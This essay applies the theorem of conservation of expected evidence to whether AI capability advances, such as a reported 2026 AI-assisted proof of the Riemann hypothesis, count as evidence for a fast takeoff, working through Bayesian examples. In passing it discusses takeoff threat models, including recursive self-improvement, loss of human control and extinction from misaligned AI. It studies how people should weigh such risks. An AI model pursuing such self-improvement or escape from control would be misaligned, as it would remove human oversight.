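# Conservation of expected evidence, and whether every capability advance can count as evidence for a fast takeoff

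## Fast takeoff, and what it means for news to be evidence

Conservation of expected evidence is a theorem of probability about credences, the probabilities a person gives to claims. A person's current credence in a claim equals the average of the credences they might hold after some observation, with each weighted by how likely they think that outcome is. The theorem applies to beliefs about anything, including whether artificial intelligence will have a "fast takeoff", a very quick passage from human-level to vastly superhuman machines. It bears on some people's habit of treating each new achievement of an AI system as a sign that a fast takeoff is coming, and on others' habit of never doing so.

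Suppose a new model solves a hard problem, and a commentator writes that the singularity now looks more likely. The remark may be sensible on its own. But suppose the commentator would have written the same about a new robot or chip, and would have explained a quiet month by saying that laboratories were keeping their best work secret. Readers could then have predicted the conclusion before the news came, and the news seems to have added nothing to it. The same applies to a sceptic who has a reason ready for discounting whatever happens.

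There were many occasions for such remarks in 2026. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how often prime numbers occur. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument, and that independent mathematicians confirmed the result with several checkers the next day. Six months earlier an OpenAI model had resolved a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September, and some seven hundred further results came out together in October.

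On the day of the Riemann announcement, *The Riemann Hypothesis Has (Likely) Fallen?* (Bauschard, 2026) raised the possibility that AI was close to improving itself. In *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Romero (2026) raised an objection to his own view: "If every event changes everything, then nothing changes at all." He replied that the events do keep breaking records. He may well be right, but a record in mathematics is evidence for a fast takeoff only if it was more likely to happen with a fast takeoff coming than without one.

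### Singularity, intelligence explosion, takeoff

"Singularity" is the least useful of the terms. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) includes a 2011 exchange in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist known for warning about superhuman AI, complained that people give the word incompatible meanings. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had used it for the point past which he could no longer imagine the future, because minds smarter than his would be shaping it. Many people now use it for a general speeding up of technology. The economist Robin Hanson, who was debating Yudkowsky, applied it to past jumps in the growth rate of the world economy, such as those that came with farming and industry. Anyone who says the singularity has become more likely therefore has to specify which meaning they intend.

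An intelligence explosion is a more definite idea, proposed by the statistician I. J. Good in 1965. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that far surpassed people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, illustrated this loop with a nuclear pile, where the reaction's growth depends on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. If k is below 1, the reaction dies away, as self-improvement would in an AI that found a few improvements to itself and then ran out. If k is above 1, the reaction grows, though not always fast. In the first man-made critical reaction, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006, and the output doubled only every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons were delayed. If k had been 1.0006 without counting the delayed neutrons,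 the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky did not argue that AI must behave like uranium, but the example shows that someone can accept the feedback loop and still not know how quickly it runs.

Takeoff usually means the passage from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it, but definitions of "fast" differ. In December 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that by "fast" he meant "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". Ten days later he added that his core argument would still hold if takeoff took two years. AI Impacts, a research group, lists a stricter usage, in which a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days and one lasting months or years is moderate.

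Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defined takeoff speed by economic growth instead. On his definition, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Even a slow takeoff would therefore involve growth of about 19% a year, against roughly 3% now. The definition depends on how abruptly growth speeds up, which can be compared with past accelerations. The *Takeoff speeds report* (Davidson 2023) compares the time each past doubling of world output took with the time taken by the doubling before it. Between 1100 and 1913 the doubling time fell by a factor of two to three at each step, and since 1913 it has fallen by a factor of less than two each time. A drop from more than four years to one would be steeper than any of these, though a similar drop may have happened around the beginnings of agriculture.

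Tom Davidson, who wrote the report at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, mostly measured takeoff by AI capability. He measured the time from when AI could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could perform all of them, weighting each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. Commentators often shorten this to 20% and 100% of jobs. "Readily" means that the change would be profitable and that firms could make it within a year if they made it a priority. Davidson didn't rely on economic output alone because it can lag behind capability. Regulation or a shortage of physical equipment might hold growth down for years while AI improved rapidly.

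These measures start from different moments, so they can classify the same future differently. Davidson's central forecast in 2023 was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to 100%, and then a year or less to greatly surpass people. Many readers called this a slow takeoff, but it is fast when measured from human-level AI onwards.

From here on, fast takeoff means that AI goes from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman in anywhere from hours to about a year. Slow takeoff means that the same transition takes years and has large effects on the world before it ends. Christiano's and Davidson's measures will be identified by name. The one-year cutoff is a convention, and it classes Yudkowsky's two-year case as slow, though he might disagree. The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* distinguishes fast progress from sudden progress,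 since progress can be very quick along a single steep curve without a jump.

### When, how fast, how dangerous

Much of the writing about the Riemann proof failed to separate three questions: when human-level AI will arrive (beliefs about this are called timelines), how fast things will move afterwards, and how dangerous this is. The Korea Daily's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) puts a mathematical result, superintelligence and the loss of human control together in a headline and a one-sentence summary. Yudkowsky's comment, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), is better reasoned but just as compressed. He wrote that people had named this problem in advance, more than any other, as the warning sign for dangerously advanced AI. He expected the methods to extend to anything one can definitely test, including the improvement of AI, and he thought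 this could eventually lead to extinction. A reader could accept the first of these claims and doubt the others.

The danger of a takeoff is the easiest thing to separate from its speed. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that a hard takeoff, his other name for a fast one, is not necessarily good or bad, because the outcome depends on the AI's goals. Speed still matters to safety because, as Davidson points out, a faster takeoff leaves less time to notice warning signs and to do safety work on systems that resemble the dangerous ones. But these effects give no reason to expect a fast takeoff.

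Timelines and takeoff speed are harder to keep apart, as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis illustrates. A week before the announcement, forecasters on Metaculus expected the problem to be solved around 2035, according to Mowshowitz, who adds that some of them had probably not updated old forecasts. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to look back on the proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken humans in arguably the hardest of mental endeavours. Someone who agrees has good reason to expect human-level AI sooner than before. But learning that a machine first proved the hypothesis in November 2026 need not favour the view that the transition after human-level AI will last six months over the view that it will last six years, because a machine would prove the hypothesis at some point on either view.

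News about when AI will arrive can be indirect evidence about takeoff speed if a person thinks the two are related, but people disagree about how. Davidson argues that, for a given difficulty of building human-level AI, a faster takeoff means a later arrival, because the weaker systems along the way do less to speed up research. An early arrival would then be some evidence for a slow takeoff. One can argue the reverse using Christiano's measure. If superhuman AI is only a few years off, the economy hardly has time for a four-year doubling first, so the takeoff would count as fast.

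### Odds, likelihood ratios and bits

A person's credence in a claim before an observation is the prior, and their credence after it is the posterior. Odds, the credence in the claim divided by the credence in its rival, make it easier to calculate how much the observation should count. A credence of 1/3 is odds of 1 to 2, and odds of 4 to 1 are a credence of 4/5, or 80%.

Bayes' rule gives the posterior. Write P(H | E) for the probability of a hypothesis H given the evidence E. Then

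P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

and the same holds for a rival hypothesis R. Divide the one equation by the other, and P(E), the overall probability of the evidence, cancels:

P(H | E) / P(R | E) = [P(H) / P(R)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | R)]

The posterior odds are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the rival is true. People tend to forget the second probability. An astonishing event can still have a likelihood ratio of 1, if it was equally improbable under both hypotheses.

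A driver whose car won't start gives a credence of 1/3 to a flat battery and 2/3 to some other fault, so the odds are 1 to 2. She switches on the headlights, which would be dim 80% of the time with a flat battery and 10% of the time with another fault. If they are dim, the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.1 = 8, the odds become 8 to 2, and her credence in a flat battery rises to 80%. If they are bright, the ratio is 0.2/0.9, or 2/9, the odds become 1 to 9, and her credence drops to 10%. She could have calculated both results before touching the switch, but they could not both have been higher than 1/3, which is what the theorem states in general form.

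A bit is a unit of evidence equal to a likelihood ratio of 2 to 1. The number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio, so dim headlights, with a ratio of 8, provide three bits of evidence for a flat battery. The number is negative for evidence against, so bright headlights provide about −2.2 bits. Bits are convenient because they add where ratios multiply, provided each new ratio takes into account what the earlier evidence had already made likely. The resulting credence also depends on the initial one. Three bits raise a credence of 50% to 89%, but a credence of 1% to only about 7.5%.

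In the Riemann example, suppose that at the start of November 2026 someone gives a 50% chance to human-level AI arriving within five years and, independently, a 50% chance to a fast takeoff rather than a slow one. Whatever the takeoff speed, this person puts the chance of an AI proof by the end of the year at 20% if human-level AI is less than five years away and 5% if it is further off. That makes 12.5% overall, close to the 10% that Williams reports skilled forecasters gave to the solution of any further Millennium problem (a short list of prize problems that includes Riemann) in the same period. If the proof then arrives, the likelihood ratio for human-level AI within five years is 4, or two bits, and the credence rises from 50% to 80%. The ratio for a fast takeoff against a slow one is 1, so that credence stays at 50%.

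The second answer changes if the person thinks the speed of takeoff is correlated with the date of human-level AI. Suppose a fast takeoff has a 70% chance if human-level AI is near and a 30% chance if it is far. The starting credence in a fast takeoff is still 50%, but the proof now raises it to 62%, only because it makes human-level AI more likely to be near. Someone persuaded by Davidson's argument might swap the two figures, and the same proof would then lower their credence to 38%.

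Williams also suggests a more direct link between the proof and takeoff speed. Solving the Riemann hypothesis may resemble the mathematical work needed to make AI models more capable, so the breakthrough might foreshadow faster progress within months. Williams may be right, but anyone who counts the proof as direct evidence for a fast takeoff has to accept that the proof was less probable in a world heading for a slow one, and needs some estimate of how much less.

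## Why the average credence after the news must equal the credence before it

In 1631 Friedrich Spee, a German Jesuit who had heard the confessions of many people condemned as witches, anonymously published an attack on the courts that tried them. *A Skeptic Looks at Witch Hunting*, an English extract from the book, follows a defendant named Gaia through the procedure. The judges count a bad life as evidence against her, since one evil leads easily to another, but they also count a good life, since witches try to seem virtuous. They take fear in prison as a sign of a guilty conscience and calm as typical of witches. If she answers every charge, they say only a witch could be so eloquent. Later, when people hear that someone has denounced them, running away is treated as proof of guilt, and staying at home is treated as a sign that the devil is holding them there.

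Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 post *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, which gave the theorem its name, opens with Spee's account. Someone who follows a single trial hears only one argument from each pair, and either can sound plausible alone, but Spee had seen enough cases to hear both.

The judges' mistake is partly arithmetic. Suppose 70% of witches lead outwardly good lives and 30% lead bad ones. A good life is then evidence of witchcraft only if fewer than 70% of innocent women lead good lives. In that case, more than 30% of innocent women lead bad lives, so a bad life is evidence of innocence. The judges could have argued that a good life was evidence of witchcraft or that a bad life was, but not both.

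### The proof

Let H be a hypothesis and E an observation that will either happen or not. If H is true, it is true either together with E or without E, and the two cases can't overlap, so

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not-E)

The probability that E and H are both true is the probability of E times the probability of H given E. The same goes for not-E, which gives

P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not-E) × P(H | not-E)

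The left side is the prior. The right side is the average of the two possible posteriors, each weighted by the probability of ending up with it. This completes the proof. The wiki of the forum LessWrong lists two older names for the result from probability textbooks, the law of total expectation and the law of iterated expectations.

In the earlier Riemann example, a person gave a 50% chance to human-level AI within five years and a 12.5% chance to an AI proof before the end of 2026. A proof would raise the 50% to 80%. If no proof comes, the person's credence should be about 45.7%, which is the value of x that solves 0.5 = 0.125 × 0.8 + 0.875 × x. Two months without a proof should therefore have lowered the person's credence by a little over four points.

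Subtracting P(H) from both sides of the equation and rearranging puts the theorem in a form that is easier to use:

P(E) × [P(H | E) − P(H)] = P(not-E) × [P(H) − P(H | not-E)]

The probability of a rise times its size equals the probability of a fall times its size. Here a 30-point rise has a probability of 12.5% and a fall of about 4.3 points has a probability of 87.5%, so both products are 3.75 points. The person could have predicted that their credence would probably fall slightly, since the theorem concerns only the average.

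The rule also applies to credences, not odds. The person's odds start at 1 to 1. They would rise to 4 to 1 after a proof and fall to about 0.84 to 1 without one, and the weighted average of those is about 1.24 to 1. Odds grow faster than credence as credence nears certainty, so the average odds rise even though the average credence stays the same.

The proof works for any number of outcomes, provided that exactly one of them will happen. (Mathematicians call such a set of outcomes a partition.) Write E₁, E₂ and so on for the outcomes, and

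P(H) = P(E₁) × P(H | E₁) + P(E₂) × P(H | E₂) + …

Suppose someone with a 30% credence in a fast takeoff assigns a 20% probability to a year of breakthroughs, 50% to a year of steady progress and 30% to a stall. If breakthroughs would raise their credence to 45% and steady progress would leave it at 30%, a stall must lower it to 20% to keep the weighted average at 30%. *In Defense of Reflection* (Huttegger, 2013) gives the version of this result for general probability spaces, which covers outcomes on a continuous scale, such as a benchmark score.

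The same equation holds at each step in a series of observations, so the expected value of the next credence is the current one, whatever has happened so far. The expected credence after ten observations, or a hundred, is therefore still today's. A sequence with this property is called a martingale, and the usual example is a gambler's money over a run of fair bets. The person whose credence rose to 80% after the Riemann proof should expect it to average 80% after the next piece of news. They shouldn't expect it to drift back towards 50%, or to keep rising because it has just risen.

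### If an advance counts for it, a stall counts against it

If a person gives some probability above zero to an observation that would lower their credence, they must also give some to an observation that would raise it. Otherwise, no posterior would be above the prior and at least one would be below it, so the average would be lower than the prior instead of equal to it. For the same reason, if some possible observation would raise the credence, another must lower it.

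A commentator who becomes more confident of a fast takeoff at every capability advance may therefore be reasoning correctly, provided they become less confident during a stall, when an advance could have come and did not. Someone whose confidence would have risen after an advance but stays the same without one has broken the rule. So has a sceptic who takes every month without an advance as a sign that progress is running out, but would not have changed their view after any breakthrough. A sceptic can consistently say that neither advances nor stalls bear on takeoff speed, but then cannot cite stalls as evidence.

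The excuse that laboratories keep their best work secret can be part of a consistent view, but only if public advances then count for less. Suppose, in the Riemann example, that laboratories would hide 60% of such proofs if human-level AI were near and 20% if it were far off. The probability of a public proof then falls from 20% to 8% if human-level AI is near, and from 5% to 4% if it is far off. Silence now lowers the person's credence only from 50% to about 49%. But the likelihood ratio of a public proof has dropped from 4 to 2, so a proof would raise the credence only to 67% instead of 80%. Yudkowsky makes the general point in his post that people can weaken the evidence against their view only by weakening the evidence for it to the same degree. A commentator who brings up secrecy after a quiet month but ignores it when an advance arrives is using two different sets of probabilities.

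### From present credences to future ones

Every term in the proof is one of the person's current credences. P(H | E) is how probable they now think H is on the supposition that E happens, but they may adopt a different credence when E does happen. Goldstein's *Temporal coherence* explains a conditional probability as the fair price today of a bet on H that is refunded if E does not occur, and stresses that this price is not the same thing as the credence a person will have after E. So it takes a further argument to show that people should expect their real future credences to average out at their present one.

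Maher (1992), in *Diachronic Rationality*, credits the requirement to Michael Goldstein, a statistician, in 1983 and the philosopher Bas van Fraassen in 1984. Van Fraassen called it the reflection principle:

P_now(H | P_later(H) = r) = r

Your present credence in H, on the supposition that your later credence will be r, should also be r. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) describes people who satisfy this principle as treating their future selves as experts. If you average the possible values of r, weighting each by how likely you think it is, you get your expected later credence, which by this principle equals your present credence.

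Van Fraassen's original argument for this requirement was that anyone who violates it will accept bets that lose money whatever happens. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if there is a fast takeoff, and a woman will buy or sell it at whatever price her credence makes fair. Her credence is 30%, but she thinks it equally likely that in a year it will be 60% or 20%, which averages 40%. A bookmaker who knows no more than she does buys the ticket from her today for $30. He also bets her $20 at even odds that her credence will fall to 20% rather than rise to 60%, which is fair by her own estimate. A year later he sells the ticket back to her at her new price, and she has lost $10 whichever way her credence moved.

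If her credence has risen to 60%, she has lost $30 on the ticket and won $20 on the side bet. If it has dropped to 20%, she has made $10 on the ticket and lost $20 on the side bet. Either way she loses $10, regardless of how fast AI takes off. That is the difference between 30% and 40% on a $100 ticket. If she had expected her credence to fall on average, the bookmaker could have taken the opposite side of every bet.

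Philosophers have disputed how much this proves. Some object that she could foresee the whole scheme and refuse the first bet. David Christensen's deeper objection is that a person whose opinions differ between this year and next is no more inconsistent than two people who disagree. Briggs answers that inference and planning would be impossible if a person's earlier and later selves were as unconnected as strangers. That reply seems right to me for planned changes of mind, but it does not cover changes that the person foresees and would not endorse.

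Goldstein's own argument, given in Troffaes and Goldstein's *A Note on the Temporal Sure Preference Principle* (2013), doesn't depend on a bookmaker. It starts from the principle that if you are certain to prefer one gamble to another at some later time, you should not strictly prefer the other now. It then considers penalties that grow with the square of a credence's error. Your later credence will be the number you prefer at that time, so you should now expect it to do at least as well as any other number you could work out by then, such as that credence minus five points. If you now thought your later credence would be five points too high on average, you would expect the lower number to do better, which contradicts the principle. The expected later credence therefore has to equal the present one. Huttegger reaches the reflection principle in a similar way for a broader class of measures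 of inaccuracy.

### Free information

The rule also underlies a result about the value of information. In 1967 I. J. Good, who had proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion two years earlier, proved that someone making a decision never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence first. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) finds an early version of this result in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. Frank Ramsey had sketched another in the 1920s.

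The driver whose car won't start has a credence of 1/3 that the battery is flat. Fitting a new battery is worth $100 to her if the old one is flat and nothing otherwise, while calling a mechanic is worth $60 either way. If she decides now, she calls the mechanic, because fitting a new battery has an expected value of only $33. If she tries the headlights first, there is a 1/3 chance that they will be dim. Her credence would then rise to 80%, and she would fit a new battery, with an expected value of $80. If the headlights are bright, she calls the mechanic, which is worth $60. Trying the headlights first therefore has an expected value of about $67, which is $7 more than deciding now.

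The general proof, which Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, sets out, is short. Let g(k, j) be what result k contributes to the expected value of act j. Someone who decides now picks a single act and adds up its contributions over all the results. Someone who waits picks the best act for each result and adds those up:

Σₖ maxⱼ g(k, j) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ g(k, j)

The left side can't be smaller, because for each result, the best act given that result is at least as good as any act chosen in advance.

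Now suppose the driver would end up 80% sure of a flat battery whatever the headlights did. She would fit the battery every time, which is worth $33 by her present estimate, and she would do better not to test the headlights. Similarly, someone who expects to become more confident of a fast takeoff whatever happens would, by their present estimates, make better decisions if they stopped reading the news.

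Good's theorem requires that the information be free and that getting it not spoil anything. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello uses up a match by lighting it to check that it is dry. The person must also expect to update properly and then act on the result. Skyrms shows that the theorem fails in evidential decision theory, which ranks acts by how good it would be to learn that one had chosen them. *Can free evidence be bad* shows that it does not extend to people with imprecise credences under the plausible existing decision rules. Someone who puts the probability of a fast takeoff at "between 10% and 40%" therefore needs further assumptions to rely on the theorem.

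### Distrusting one's future self

The best-known exceptions to the reflection principle involve people who foresee that something will go wrong with their thinking. In Maher's example, a man is sure that he can't drive safely after ten drinks and that after ten drinks he will think he can. He should not trust that later opinion now. Briggs's example involves ordinary forgetting. You are eating spaghetti tonight, and you know that one day you will have forgotten this dinner and will remember only that you had spaghetti on 10% of nights. Your credence that you are eating spaghetti tonight should not fall to 10% now just because it will later.

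Briggs restricts the principle to people who are certain that they will update correctly, on evidence that is true. Everyone else should correct for the error they expect:

P_now(H | P_later(H) = r) = r − D

where D is the amount by which they expect the later credence r to exceed what the evidence will support. In one of Briggs's examples, you are 90% sure that a magician knows how a fair coin landed, and you know that he will convince you completely whatever he says. Suppose you learn that you will end up certain of heads. Your credence in heads now should be 95%, made up of the 90% chance that he knows and half of the remaining 10%, for a lucky guess. D is five points.

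This exception comes up often with AI. A person may know that they overreact to polished demonstrations, or that after a few dull months they forget how much the last advance surprised them. They can then expect their later credence to differ, on average, from their current one without being incoherent today. But the exception doesn't justify the later credence. If they expect their credence to be ten points too high after the next launch, they should subtract ten points when the launch comes.

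Briggs makes no such allowance for a scientist at a small university who believes they have made a discovery but knows that most scientists in that position come to doubt theirs within three months, and with good reason. If the scientist expects those doubts to be justified, they should lower their credence now. Likewise, someone who is confident that next year's models will rightly convince them of a fast takeoff has no reason to wait for those models before believing in one.

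The rule applies only to one's own credence, so a person can expect someone else's to change on average. *Information Validates the Prior* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2021) proves that, under certain conditions, one person should expect more informative evidence to bring another's average estimate closer to her own prior. Suppose a believer has a 70% credence in a fast takeoff and a sceptic has 20%. They agree that some advance has an 80% chance of happening if takeoff will be fast and a 40% chance if it will be slow. The believer expects the sceptic's credence to average about 25% after they learn whether the advance happened, while the sceptic expects the believer's to average about 62%. Both forecasts are consistent with the rule, because each person expects no average change in their own credence.

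### Ambiguous evidence

The philosopher Kevin Dorst offers a more direct challenge. In *Rational Polarization* (2023), he argues that people can rationally predict which way their opinions will move on average if the evidence is ambiguous, meaning that it isn't obvious what the rational response to it would be.

His central example is a word search. Someone tosses a fair coin and shows Haley a string of letters with gaps, which some word fits if and only if the coin landed heads. When there is a word, Haley finds it half the time. If she finds one, she is certain of heads. If she doesn't, the standard calculation gives her a credence of 1/3 in heads. Her chance of finding a word is 1/4, so her expected credence is 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/3, or 1/2, as the theorem requires.

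But a string with a hidden word in it may look promising in ways she can't identify. Suppose, for illustration, that her credence should be 2/3 when she has missed a word and 1/3 when there is no word. Her expected credence is then 1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/3, which is 7/12, or about 58%. Her credence moves towards the truth in all three cases, but on average it moves towards heads, because the search helps her more when there is a word to find.

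One reply to *Rational Polarization*, *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, defends the standard Bayesian view. Dorst's result faces an obvious difficulty, because Haley's credence is 2/3 only when the coin landed heads. If she noticed that it was 2/3, she could conclude with certainty that the coin had landed heads. The result therefore depends on her being rationally unsure what her own credence ought to be. A standard Bayesian model doesn't allow for that uncertainty, though many people seem to have it when they look at a puzzle.

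Even if Dorst is right, his argument does not justify a commentator who finds support in everything. Dorst counts an update as rational only if it respects the value of evidence, in the sense of Good's theorem, and he proves that by this standard predictable polarization can be rational only where there is ambiguity. An update that raised Haley's credence in all three cases would fail his test, because she would expect to lose by acting on it.

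Evidence about AI is often ambiguous in this way. A computer can check whether a proof is correct, but it can't settle whether the proof is a sign that AI will soon speed up its own development. A person who searches for such signs may recognise a clear one at once but be unsure what to make of finding none, so Dorst's argument might allow them to expect their credence to drift somewhat towards a fast takeoff. It would also allow someone who searches for signs of a plateau to expect a drift the other way.

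### New arguments and new hypotheses

People also change their minds by thinking or hearing an argument, without observing anything new about the world. Much of the debate about takeoff relies on this kind of reasoning. For example, Davidson's argument that a faster takeoff means a later arrival could change how someone interprets an early breakthrough. Troffaes and Goldstein point out that nobody can list all their future reflections in advance as a set of outcomes, so the simple proof does not cover changes of mind that come from reflection.

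The rule survives in a weaker form when a person can say nothing about what they will learn except that it will leave them with some new credence, a case that Skyrms and Huttegger both consider. If this person regards the coming change as genuine learning, meaning that they accept the reflection principle for it, their expected credence must still equal their present one. Someone about to read a book in favour of a fast takeoff may not know its arguments, but can ask how often such books convince them and how often they leave them less convinced than before. If the books always convince them, they should either raise their credence before reading or, as with the magician, attribute some of the effect to the author's eloquence.

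The theorem does not cover a hypothesis that a person has never thought of, because such a hypothesis has no prior credence for the average to equal. Huttegger's version applies only to propositions that the person can already express. Suppose someone divides their credence between a fast and a slow takeoff, and a colleague then suggests that AI might reach human level and stay there for decades. The credence for this new possibility has to come from the other two, and the theorem does not determine how much to move.

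This happens with AI, where people are trying to describe something without close precedent, but it is also easy to abuse. Before the quiet month, people could already have considered that laboratories hide their results, so someone who raises the idea only afterwards has not discovered a new hypothesis. If a person sets aside 10% in advance for "neither fast nor slow", the rule does apply to that credence, and they can ask what would raise or lower it.

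## Whether a long run of advances can keep raising the probability

A person can become more confident of a fast takeoff at every capability advance, however many arrive in a row, as long as a stall would have made them less confident each time. The more strongly they expected an advance, the further a stall has to lower their confidence.

### Ten advances in a row

Suppose someone assigns a 20% probability to a fast takeoff and 80% to a slow one. They think each period of a few months has a 90% chance of bringing an advance if takeoff will be fast and an 80% chance if it will be slow. These invented figures suit someone who expects plenty of progress either way. The overall probability of an advance in the first period is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8, or 82%.

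The prior odds are 1 to 4. An advance has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.8, or 9/8, which makes the odds 9 to 32 and the credence 22.0%. A stall has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.2, or 1/2, which makes the odds 1 to 8 and the credence 11.1%. The average is the prior, as it must be:

0.82 × 22.0% + 0.18 × 11.1% = 20%

Ten advances in a row multiply the odds by (9/8)¹⁰, about 3.25, and raise the credence to about 45%. The person has made no mistake, even though the credence rises at every step. But one stall halves the odds, which cancels about six advances. Measured in bits, each advance adds 0.17 to the log-odds and each stall subtracts 1.

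Before the first period, the person gives ten straight advances a probability of only about 16%. The full range of results after ten periods looks like this:

| Stalls in ten periods | Probability beforehand | Credence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 44.8% |
| One | 29.2% | 26.5% |
| Two | 28.0% | 13.8% |
| Three | 17.3% | 6.7% |
| Four or more | 9.9% | 2.6% on average |

The credences in the last column, weighted by the probabilities in the middle one, average 20%.

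Suppose the person updates correctly on advances but ignores stalls. Given their own estimates of how often advances come, their credence will average about 40% after ten periods, double its starting value. A sceptic with the same estimates who updates correctly on stalls but ignores advances will average about 9%.

A believer may also treat stalls as the ominous sign, perhaps because a fast takeoff might begin inside a laboratory that had stopped publishing. If an advance has a 70% chance in each period when takeoff will be fast and an 80% chance when it will be slow, a stall raises the credence in a fast takeoff from 20% to 27%, but an advance lowers it to 18%. Yudkowsky's example in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* is the wartime claim that the absence of sabotage was evidence of a Japanese-American fifth column, which implies that sabotage would have been evidence against one.

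How far a stall lowers the credence depends on how strongly the person expected an advance. In the main example, a stall takes away 8.9 points and an advance adds just under 2, because advances are about four and a half times as likely as stalls. Suppose instead that the probability of an advance in each period is only 18% if takeoff will be fast and 16% if it will be slow. The likelihood ratio of an advance is still 9/8, so one advance still raises the credence from 20% to 22.0%, but a stall lowers it only to 19.6%. Someone who has been predicting a breakthrough every few months should therefore lower their credence much more after a year without one than someone who thinks breakthroughs are rare.

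If an advance has a 90% probability under both hypotheses, the likelihood ratio is 1, as it was for takeoff speed in the Riemann example. The credence therefore stays at 20% no matter how many advances occur.

The climb to 45% also assumes that the chance of an advance in a slow-takeoff world stays at 80% however many advances have already come, which few people would accept on reflection. Suppose instead that the person thinks advances in such a world are equally likely to come in 90% of periods or in 70%. The average is still 80%, so the first advance counts exactly as before. But each advance makes the 90% rate more plausible, and at that rate advances are as common in a slow takeoff as in a fast one. Ten in a row now raise the credence to about 32% instead of 45%. Each further advance raises it by less, and no run, however long, can take it past one third. Most people who follow AI are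 probably closer to this case than to the first, since hardly anyone knows how many breakthroughs to expect on the way to a slow takeoff.

### Predicting the direction of an update

The person in the main example is 82% sure that their credence is about to go up. This can be rational, because a likely small rise can be balanced by an unlikely large fall. Many people think it shows a mistake, since a rational person who foresees a rise should already have made it. An old entry on the LessWrong wiki, *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, tells readers who can anticipate the direction of an update to "just go ahead and update now". That advice is right only when they expect their credence to change on average. A later version of the entry makes clear that the rule covers the size of updates as well.

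In *Predictable Updating About AI Risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith corrects the mistake with an example about an election. If you are 99% sure that Trump has won and are about to open a newspaper that will settle the question, you should be 99% sure that your credence will rise. But you shouldn't raise it before you read the newspaper, because the likely one-point rise is balanced by a 1% chance of a 99-point fall.

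Carlsmith's main concern in the essay is the probability that misaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe, which he calls "doom". Takeoff speed is a separate matter, but the arithmetic is the same. He imagines someone in 2023 who is 80% sure that GPT-6, a future OpenAI model, will be "scary smart". This person's credence in doom would be 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their present credence should therefore be

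0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

They expect, with 80% confidence, to become more worried. The likely rise is 8 points, and the unlikely fall is 32.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Anyone who held those figures in 2023 and found the model scary smart should have moved from 42% to 50% as a result. If they moved to 80%, either they had learned something else in the meantime or their 2023 figures were wrong.

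The second possibility worries Carlsmith. People asked about a distant model may rely on a gut feeling formed before they have used it. Suppose they think GPT-6 has an 80% chance of being scary smart, and they put doom at 20% if it is and 10% otherwise, which makes 18% overall. They might then use GPT-6, find it scary smart, and put doom at 50%. They expected the model to be that capable but misjudged how they would react to it. A bookmaker could profit from the gap, as in the earlier example of the $100 ticket.

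Forecasts of whether something will happen by a deadline move especially predictably. In the discussion of *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, one contributor considers a person who is 50% sure that doom will come within ten years, with every week equally likely. As long as nothing happens, their credence falls by about a tenth of a point a week on average. Their only large update is the jump to certainty if doom occurs. A well-reasoned forecast of this kind usually falls slightly hundreds of times in a row.

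A person can even expect their beliefs to move away from what they think is true. Carlsmith credits this example to Katja Grace. You are in a boat on a river, and you are 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, there will be a sign a mile ahead saying so. A waterfall would have a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your credence that you will die is 8%. You are 80% sure that you will see no sign at the one-mile point, which would raise your credence to 10%. So you expect to become more worried, even though you expect to survive.

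Claims about takeoff work the same way if they include a date. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance to human-level AI by 2035, and a 20% chance to a fast takeoff if it arrives by then. Their credence in "human-level AI by 2035, followed by a fast takeoff" is 12%. As AI approaches human level, that figure should predictably climb towards 20%, while their credence that a takeoff would be fast if one happens stays at 20%. Someone who reports only the combined figure will seem to be finding evidence for a fast takeoff in every advance, when the advances are only evidence about timelines.

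The size of the expected rise is still limited. A passenger who sees no sign and jumps to 50% has either learned something about how big the waterfall is or had the wrong figures at the start. Carlsmith also points out that the example only works if nobody can tell a big waterfall from a small one until they are close. Some people describe fast takeoff this way and expect no warning before it begins. If they are right, neither stalls nor advances should change their confidence. Carlsmith recalls hearing someone worried about AI say in 2018 that they would accept empirical arguments for concern "but only a priori arguments for comfort", which would let observations raise their concern but never lower it.

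### Drifting towards the truth

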